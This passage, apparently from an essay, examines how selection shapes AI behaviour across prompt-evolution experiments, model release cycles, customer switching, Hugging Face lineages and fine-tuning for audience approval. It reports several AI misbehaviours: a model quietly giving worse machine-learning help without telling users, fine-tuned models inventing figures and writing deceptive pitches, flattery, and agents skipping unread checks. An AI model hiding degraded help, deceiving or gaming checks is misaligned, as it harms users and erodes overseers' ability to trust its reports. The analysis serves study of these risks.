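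A neutral control keeps the copying process but chooses parents at random, so any consistent trend must come from transmission rather than selection. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects the changes AIs make to their successors to be strongly directed, unlike mutations in DNA. This would make neutral controls more important for AI than for bacteria.

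The correction is only approximate. If the firm with four agents had copied each of them once, their average flattery would have risen from 25% to 30%, a bias of 5 points. Under selection, the transmission term was only 4 points, because the firm made more copies of agent D, whose notes changed least. Subtracting the neutral result from the total would therefore put the effect of selection at 6.5 points instead of the true 7.5.

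### Twenty agents in a market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that deals with all these problems. Each population had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

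Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one). Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers' program replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

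In the neutral condition, which had no money, the program removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of random parents. The researchers ran each condition ten times. No agent in any condition knew the rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have succeeded by planning.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Agents replaced per round | Turnovers of the population | Founders with descendants at the end |
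|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

Taken alone, the neutral result, a rise from 38% to 67%, has a p-value of 0.039, meaning that chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time if there were no real trend. The researchers made 12 such tests, and correcting for that raises the value to 0.117, which is not statistically significant. But ten runs is a small sample, and a 29-point rise is too large to dismiss. Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate and answers more accurate.

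For this reason the neutral condition is a better baseline than the first round. The accuracy market ended 27 points above the neutral condition, less than half of its 57-point rise from the first round. The token market ended 57 points below the neutral condition, about twice its 27-point fall from the first round, so selection there may have had to overcome an opposing bias. Both differences from the neutral condition are significant. The extra tokens in the accuracy market are not significant, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute them to selection.

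However, comparison with this baseline probably understates the accuracy market's effect, because the neutral condition replaced almost three times as many agents per round. That gave rewriting more opportunities to raise accuracy.

In an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, the more successful half of a group of agents passed advice to newcomers over ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those using GPT-4o. The experiment had no control, so, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, it could not separate the effect of selection from that of a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies.

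The neutral condition also shows how much luck can change the population in 25 rounds. On average, only 6.7 of the 20 founding agents still had descendants at the end, and the most successful founder's line made up 32% of the population. From the family tree alone, that founder's luck could be mistaken for the effect of an excellent prompt. In the token market, the leading line made up 93%, and in eight of ten runs every final agent descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

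### How fast the agents changed

Counting rounds makes these changes look slower than they were. The accuracy market replaced 0.74 agents per round, or 18.5 in all, which is about 0.9 turnovers of a population of 20. The token market replaced about 50 agents, or 2.5 turnovers. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in less than one turnover.

By comparison, a variant with a 37% share and a twofold advantage would only just reach a majority in 0.9 generations. The comparison is rough, because a population's accuracy is not the share of one variant. The 48 generations calculated earlier do not apply here because good prompts were not rare at the start and selection was severe. An agent that got its first three answers wrong went bankrupt, and only the top five survivors could become parents. Rewriting may also have helped.

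Selection in the token market was incomplete in the last round. An agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the average was 160, so a typical agent was still losing 60 units a round.

A turnover that takes 25 rounds lasts less than half an hour if a market settles its accounts every minute, and about six months if a manager reviews a firm's agents once a week. When selection is this severe, the speed of change depends mostly on how often a person or program removes the losers and copies the winners.

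### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell sharply in the token market, even though the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, so removing agents that use many tokens also removes the more accurate ones. The surviving prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the accuracy market had lines like "Double-check your calculations".

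The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition. The link therefore comes from how the model does arithmetic and existed before any market acted on it.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the selection term to several traits at once. For two traits, it gives

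change in accuracy = Var(accuracy) × f₁ + Cov(accuracy, tokens) × f₂

where f₁ is the effect of accuracy on fitness when token use stays the same, and f₂ is the effect of token use when accuracy stays the same. In the token market f₁ was zero, because mistakes cost nothing. But f₂ was negative and the covariance was positive, so accuracy had to fall. With a correlation of 0.82, selection that lowers token use by one standard deviation (a measure of how much agents differ) also lowers accuracy by about 0.82 of a standard deviation.

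Under the same formula, f₁ would be positive if customers penalised mistakes, and accuracy would not decline as long as the first term outweighed the second. Pilgrim and colleagues propose a market with both prices as a follow-up.

Müller and colleagues worry that more capable AIs will be harder to control. Their worry depends on a correlation of the same kind, between how capable an AI is and how hard it is to check. The neutral condition suggests a way to test for this correlation without waiting for evidence from a market. Researchers could make a few hundred variants of an agent, measure both traits in each, and calculate how strongly they correlate. The result would apply only to that model and that way of making variants, since the traits might correlate differently in another model.

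### Limits of the market experiment

The experiment shows that these conditions are enough for prompts to evolve, but not how often the conditions occur. It used only one model and one type of problem. The researchers chose five-digit numbers because a pilot had suggested that accuracy would start near 50%, leaving room for it to rise or fall. On easier sums, a silent agent might be as accurate as a careful one, in which case cutting tokens would do no harm.

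The agents never traded, talked or competed for customers. In the token market, they could get nine out of ten questions wrong and still collect 100 units each time. Most customers who checked the answers would stop paying, so the result is a better guide to work that nobody checks, such as summaries of documents the reader will never open.

The researchers also decided which agents went bankrupt and which became parents, so this was a breeder scenario, although they weren't breeding for wrong answers. Their rules affect the speed of selection as well as its direction. If new agents had descended from any survivor instead of the top five, or if each agent had started with 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the same prompts would probably have spread more slowly. An average founder in the token market lost 209 units a round, so its 1,000 units would run out in the fifth round. With 10,000 units,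 it would have lasted until the 48th round, long after the experiment ended.

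## Selection between developers' model releases

Replacing a company's main model takes months, because people have to train a new one, test it, release it and wait for customers to switch. Selection between releases is therefore much slower than selection between agents, where a program can replace a bankrupt agent in seconds. Selection between releases is also easy to date, because developers publish each model's release date and planned shutdown date.

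### From candidate to retirement

Before a release, a developer trains candidate models, which may differ in their data, settings or length of training. Staff score them on tests. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, the model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Employees and a sample of users may also try the candidates.

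The developer then releases one candidate and drops the others. Suppose it trained ten and picks the one with the highest test score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery correlates at 0.3 with the score, the winner will also be almost half a standard deviation more flattering than the average candidate, although the developer never tested for flattery. A developer with only one candidate can't select this way and can only release the model, hold it back or train it further.

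Sales and complaints influence what developers release next. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Opus 5 as an answer to some of the complaints about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's more expensive model. Developers eventually have to retire old models to free up computers for new ones, which is the reason Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives for retiring its models.

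A new model can inherit traits from its predecessors. If the developer continues training an existing model, the new one starts from the old weights. Even a model trained from scratch may share data, user ratings and training methods with earlier ones. Developers also reuse written specifications of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which trainers and automatic graders use to decide which answers to reward. A mistake in such a document can affect every model trained on it.

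Earlier models also contribute directly to new ones. A developer can train a new model on answers an old one wrote, or use the old model to grade the new one's answers. If the grader gives flattery higher scores, the new model will learn to flatter, even though the two share no weights. Older models also write the software for training their successors. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound if models come to build their successors.

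### Release and retirement dates

The table lists each model that was its developer's most capable general offering at launch. It excludes cheaper and specialised models. A model counts as retired once it is no longer available through the developer's API, the connection that customers' software uses.

| Model | Released | Days since previous flagship | Retirement, actual or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
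| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | – | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 84 | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 83 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 | Not before 24 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | Not before 5 February 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | Not before 16 April 2027 |
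| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | Not before 28 May 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | Not before 9 June 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 | Not before 1 September 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 | Not before 9 November 2027 |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | – | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | 1 April 2027 |
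| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | None announced |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 | None announced |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | None announced |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | None announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | None announced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | None announced |

Anthropic's dates come from its deprecations page and *Release notes*. The intervals for the two earliest Claude models use the dates in the models' technical names, which can differ from the launch dates by some days. OpenAI's dates come from its *Changelog* and list of planned shutdowns and, for releases before June 2026 and for GPT-6.2 Astra, from endoflife.date, a community record of software lifetimes.

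The median interval between model releases is 70 days at Anthropic and 76 at OpenAI, or about five generations a year at each. The table leaves out Google, the other leading American developer, whose pace may differ.

Developers keep older models available after releasing new ones. On 17 November 2026, customers could still use eight of Anthropic's eleven flagships and all nine of OpenAI's. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5, but GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when it shuts down. Chat apps can drop models sooner. Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from its app in January 2026, five months before it retired Opus 4 from the API and almost seven months before it retired Opus 4.1.

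Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models and three for specialised versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. Some previews may get only two weeks. These periods protect customers whose software depends on a model, but they keep its flaws in use for longer.

Retirement may not be permanent, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again in some form. It also interviews models before retiring them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were generally neutral about its retirement but included a request for a standard interview process, which Anthropic then developed. Preserved weights would let the company check whether a trait has grown stronger from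 one model to the next. Outside researchers can't make that comparison with retired models unless Anthropic gives them access.

### Whether point releases count

Under the definition of generation time, a point release counts as a generation if it replaces the model people were using, however small the change in version number. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering had no new version number. OpenAI also offers whichever model ChatGPT currently uses under the name "chat-latest". The company changed that model in June, August and October 2026, and software that used the name switched automatically.

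Counting only whole-number versions gives a much slower pace. About 13 months passed between Opus 4 and Fable 5, and between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses "generation" in this sense, placing Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 in the same one. This may be the right count for traits that only a large redesign can change.

At the other extreme, Anthropic launched 16 models between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2, including cheaper ones, or about 12 a year. That count treats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model, because Anthropic describes their capabilities as the same and restricts Mythos to approved customers. But 12 a year is too high an estimate of how often models are replaced, because a small, cheap model does not replace a flagship.

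| What counts as a generation | Generations per year | From 1% to 50% at s = 0.1 | From 1% to 50% at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number versions | 0.9 | 52 years | 7 years |
| All flagships | 5 | 9 to 10 years | 15 to 17 months |
| Every Claude launch | 12 | 4 years | Under 7 months |

The middle row is the best estimate for behaviour that further training can change, such as flattery. The generation time is longer for customers who switch models only when their current one is shut down. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, so a business that waits for the shutdown will skip GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 and get all their changes in behaviour at once.

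### Few lineages and large changes

The formula behind those times assumes a large population in which a variant can start at 1% and grow smoothly. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and each usually has one flagship model. If one of five equally large developers adopts a trait, the trait's share jumps from zero to 20%.

When only a few model lineages compete, luck can easily outweigh a slight preference for one of them. One company may gain because it secured more chips, or because a rival's training run failed. In population genetics, drift dominates when the selective advantage per generation times the effective population size is less than 1. With five lineages, the advantage must therefore be at least 0.2 per generation before selection reliably matters more than chance.

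Revenue share is nevertheless shifting quickly between lineages. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 each year. With five releases a year, Anthropic's advantage is 0.2 to 0.27 per release.

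This advantage belongs to the company as a whole, not to any one trait of its models. Customers may choose Claude because it writes good code, but they also get its tone, its habits and any unnoticed flaws, and those traits become more common along with the coding ability. Sales figures alone aren't enough to tell which trait customers wanted. The same problem arose in the token market, where accuracy fell because it was correlated with token use.

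Each release also bundles many changes. A new flagship model may have different data, new training methods and a different specification, and customers can only accept or reject the changes together. An update that makes a model much better at coding but slightly less honest will probably spread. A developer, however, can train another candidate without the unwanted change, which neither customers nor natural selection can do.

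For the same reason, each release is a chance to make corrections. Every new copy depends on a decision by a company that can run more tests, retrain the model or refuse to release it. The old model is usually still running, so a delay leaves customers with a slightly worse product rather than none. A developer can also suspend access to a model after launch. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, and restored access on 1 July. Opus 4.8 had come out two weeks before the suspension.

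A new release helps a developer remove a flaw only if the developer knows about the flaw and wants to remove it. A company that releases five models a year has five chances to remove traits it dislikes and to strengthen traits that raise its models' test scores.

### Whether competition rewards safety

Hendrycks's argument that competition erodes safety applies to release dates too, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic acknowledges that, without global coordination, companies will have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure. It expects it would slow or pause development if other leading developers did so and it could verify this. It thinks a pause by one company alone would achieve much less, mainly because another company would take the lead.

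However, developers also have commercial reasons to compete on alignment. A business can't leave an agent working overnight if the agent ignores instructions or invents results. Anthropic reports that its staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, including on the hardest tasks. Fewer corrections save customers time, so a model that does what people intend should sell better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system that monitors the model's agentic work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. Both companies describe the models that replace older ones as "safer and more capable".

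Bad behaviour can also damage a developer's reputation. At launch, Fable 5 gave worse help with machine-learning research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that researchers reacted angrily and the policy quickly changed. The restriction remained, but Fable 5 would now tell users when it refused such a request or passed it to a less capable model. This is encouraging evidence that competition can reward honesty, but the researchers could object only because they had found out about the hidden restriction.

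Sales figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic has built its reputation partly on safety, and by Todd's figures it has grown faster than OpenAI, so caution evidently hasn't stopped it from growing. But comparing two companies can't separate the effect of caution from the effects of better coding, lower prices or different customers.

Flattery is a better test, because models should have become more or less flattering over successive releases if competition had strongly selected for or against it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend after 2024, so competition between developers seems not to have removed this flaw.

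It would help to know whether companies are moving resources away from safety. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. So far, the evidence suggests that competition penalises failures that customers can see, but there is little evidence either way about hidden ones.

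### METR's estimate of acceleration

If AI systems now do much of the work of building AI, the release cycle might no longer be slow. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

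Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that it rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

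That interval excludes uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals'. The best models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests, which makes it harder to distinguish between them.

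METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to avoid disclosing information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of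 the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Anthropic's own estimates had been close to METR's. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Whether the figure reaches two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

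The redactions are a good reason to treat "twice as fast" as a judgement by informed outsiders rather than a measurement anyone can repeat. Still, an increase of 1.3 times would be a substantial change within a year.

### AI's share of the work

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's new code. By the second quarter of 2026, it wrote more than 80%, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code rather than their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company suspects is also somewhat too high.

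Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how an increase in lines of code affects research output. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) found that an eightfold increase implied more than a doubling of a researcher's total output under every economic model considered, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Researchers can become much faster without models improving at the same rate, because progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Improving methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives these two equal weight, so labour must increase by the square of the speedup in methods, and a threefold speedup needs nine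 times as much labour. Because new ideas also become harder to find, Cotra's very uncertain estimate for today is about ten times as much labour.

Most of the work of producing the next model is getting faster, though human code review has become a bottleneck. People still decide which problems to work on and can still refuse the resulting model. In one study, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

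### Faster improvement and more frequent releases

METR's estimate is of how fast models improve, not how often new ones replace old ones. At Anthropic, the average gap between flagships was 74 days from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, and 58 days from then until Fable 5.2. Releases have therefore become about a quarter more frequent while the rate of improvement has roughly doubled, which suggests that each release now brings about 1.6 times as much improvement as before. This is a rough estimate because the first average comes from only three gaps. Anthropic's Opus line shows even less sign of a faster cycle, since 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 5 model, details here* describes its two-month gap as usual.

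Larger changes between releases affect selection differently from more frequent releases. If releases came twice as often, a developer would choose between candidates twice as often. If each release changes twice as much, the developer makes the same number of choices, but each one covers more new behaviour. Its testers then have more to check in the same number of weeks. Some of what they need to check is also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

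Public releases also give an incomplete picture of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation untenable and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The release cycle limits how quickly a trait can reach customers, but not how quickly it can spread inside a company. Staff at Anthropic used Mythos Preview before the company announced it, and they can switch to a newer internal model without a launch or 60 days' notice. If engineers prefer an unreleased model because it finishes tasks quickly, partly by skipping checks that nobody reads, that model will write more of the code that trains its successor. This tendency to skip checks may influence the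 next model before a public release gives customers a chance to object.

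## Selection by customers who choose, fine-tune and deploy models

Once a developer puts a model on sale, customers decide how much work it gets. A business can switch to a different model, alter an open-weight model to suit its needs, or build a model into products and procedures that come to depend on it. Switching may take an afternoon and building a model in may take years, so selection by customers has no single generation time. The ranges below are rough.

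| Decision | What it changes | Time for one round | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between hosted models | How much work each model gets | Hours to weeks | Tests, habit |
| Fine-tuning or merging open-weight models | The traits of a new copy | Days to weeks | Collecting data, checking the result |
| Building a model into products | How long a model stays in use | Months to years | Reworking everything that depends on the model |

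### How fast use moves after a release

OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets software send requests to hundreds of models through one connection, so switching models can be as simple as changing a setting. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses OpenRouter's daily figures for 249 models from January to April 2025 to examine three model releases. After each release, use of the new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks.

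A model that goes from 1% of an app's requests to half of them in three weeks is spreading very fast compared with the release cycle. Its odds (its share divided by the share of all other models) must grow by about 24% a day. At that rate, it would have 99% of the requests three weeks later. In Fradkin's data, adoption levelled off instead, probably because customers want different things. Two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, each used a mix of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used in both, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per input token and scored 72.9% on a coding test against Claude's 60.4%.

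Claude 3.7 Sonnet's users came mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Fradkin saw no obvious fall in the use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. Those customers stayed with Anthropic, so the traits that spread were whatever Anthropic had put into its new model. Use of rival models did not visibly fall after the two Gemini releases either. But traffic on OpenRouter grew from 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day over the period, so a model whose use stayed level throughout would have lost about four-fifths of its share.

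OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers and people who chat with fictional characters. The data leave out ChatGPT's own app, where users' habits may be stronger. With three releases and no control group, other causes also can't be ruled out, such as a large app joining the marketplace in the same month as a release.

By July 2026, customers were moving between companies as well. According to 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a *Financial Times* report, leading Chinese models had overtaken Claude and ChatGPT on OpenRouter. The start-up Lindy had replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's V4, and its founder said this saved millions of dollars. The delivery company DoorDash was giving simpler jobs to Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and only the hardest to Anthropic's Fable. When many firms divide work this way, a trait can spread among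 models used for one kind of job and die out among those used for another. Firms choose cheap models for the simple jobs, where people are also less likely to read the output closely.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first removing it. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Businesses could still use GPT-4o through the API.

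OpenAI had already rolled back the flattering update of April 2025, so that was not the version that returned. Still, the episode shows that a small group of attached users can keep a variant in use for half a year after its developer first tried to remove it. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people. Experiments on flattery measure average preferences, which would miss such a group. But OpenAI ran every copy in the app, so it was able to remove the model there on a date it chose.

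### Family trees on Hugging Face

Customers who download a model can also change it. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed the family trees of models across Hugging Face from the labels that uploaders attach to them. A label can name the parent model and the kind of change: fine-tuning, an adapter (a small set of added weights), quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines) or a merge (combining the weights of several models). Some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations. If an uploader left out the label, the model appears to have no parent.

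To compare relatives, the researchers treated each model's descriptive data as its DNA and measured how many terms two models shared, giving rare terms more weight. They then looked at how single traits changed from parent to child:

- Licences differed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs. The changes mostly ran from licences that restrict use, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms.
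- The listed task differed in 23% of pairs, for example from translation to text generation.
- Children supported fewer languages than their parents, and the drift was strongly towards English.
- A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had documentation that described itself as automatically generated.

The changes were far from random. A single ranking of the 20 most common licence types predicted the direction of 84% of licence changes, compared with about half expected by chance.

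This is good evidence of descent with change, but it does not show that any of these traits was selected for. In the Price equation, a difference between a parent and its child falls under the transmission term, not the selection term, so permissive licences could become more common even if every model had the same number of children.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drift towards English reflects a large market for English-language products. That market might lead people who fine-tune models to drop other languages, which is transmission bias, or to build more often on models that are already English-only, which is selection. Separating the two would require comparing how many children English-only and multilingual models have, and the study does not report that comparison.

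It does report that fine-tuned models are far more likely to have offspring than adapters or quantized models are. Some kinds of model are therefore copied more than others, but perhaps only because people usually quantize a model to run it, not to build on it. Models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those of academic papers, get 29 times as many downloads as models without one. The identifier may attract users, or the makers of popular models may be more likely to request one.

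### Fine-tuning for approval

The Hugging Face data describe models without testing how they behave. El and Zou (2025) measured behaviour in *Moloch's Bargain* by fine-tuning two small open-weight models to win over an audience. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. They did the same with campaign speeches, judged by simulated voters, and with social media posts about news stories, judged by simulated users. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts they were given.

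The results below come from a version of the training in which each model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the texts. A win rate of 50% means no gain over the original model.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | Deceptive pitches or invented figures, before and after | Other harmful output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% | – |
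| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% | Populist language, 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% | Populist language, 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe acts, 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts, 1.0% to 1.4% |

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look steeper by pairing results from different models. It reports 6.3% more sales alongside 14% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. It also reports 4.9% more votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, although the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

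Some of the changes are also small in absolute terms. The test set had 1,024 products, so Llama went from about 23 deceptive pitches to about 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence, since the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49. Llama invented fewer figures in its posts after training. "Disinformation" here means any figure that was not in the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article had at least 78.

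El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short life stories. The models again won more contests than before training, and misleading pitches and populist language again became more common. But invented figures in speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Training for approval therefore seems to produce exaggeration fairly reliably, while the other harms depend on who is judging.

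Real people responded to the trained Llama model much as the simulated customers had, preferring its pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This check covered only one model and one task.

Selection begins when a business keeps the fine-tuned version because it sells more. The business would probably notice the extra sales long before the extra deception. If the fine-tuned version's pitch is preferred 56.2% of the time, about 500 choices between paired pitches give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a rise in deceptive pitches from 2.28% to 2.60% with the same reliability would require checking about 36,000 pitches from each version. One round of fine-tuning took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so a large business could train a version, test its sales and adopt it within a week without learning whether its pitches were deceptive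 more often.

### Users who copy each other

*Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes customers as the means by which models reproduce, since a satisfied buyer pays for the next version. It describes the resulting pressure as fairly benign. In its account, buyers reward both usefulness and sycophancy, and the main danger comes from buyers such as armies, which want effective weapons and obedience. This view is reasonable for harms to the buyer but less convincing for harms to others, such as when a shop's AI misleads the shop's customers.

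The harm can also fall on other users of AI. Suppose many people's assistants share an online service that slows down under heavy use. An assistant serves its owner well by sending as many requests as it can, but if they all do so, everyone waits. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of conflict with 512 simulated users. Each user had one of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and told it to be either cooperative or selfish. The models had written their strategies in advance as short programs, so hundreds could run together.

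The assistants played three games: paying into a shared fund, contributing enough to prevent a disaster, and harvesting a resource that grows back. After each round of games, every user looked at one other user chosen at random and could copy that person's model and instruction. If the other user had done better by an amount d, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of copying was

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This gives 50% when both did equally well and 73% at the largest possible difference. A small amount of random change kept every option available.

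In all three games, only 9% to 19% of users in groups of 64 still gave cooperative instructions at the end, and the groups' total payoff was between 4% and 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. Groups of four did better, with 18% to 56% of users cooperative and payoffs of 57% to 91% on the same scale. Group size matters because a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who then do so well that others copy them. If half of all users are cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four will be all cooperators, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

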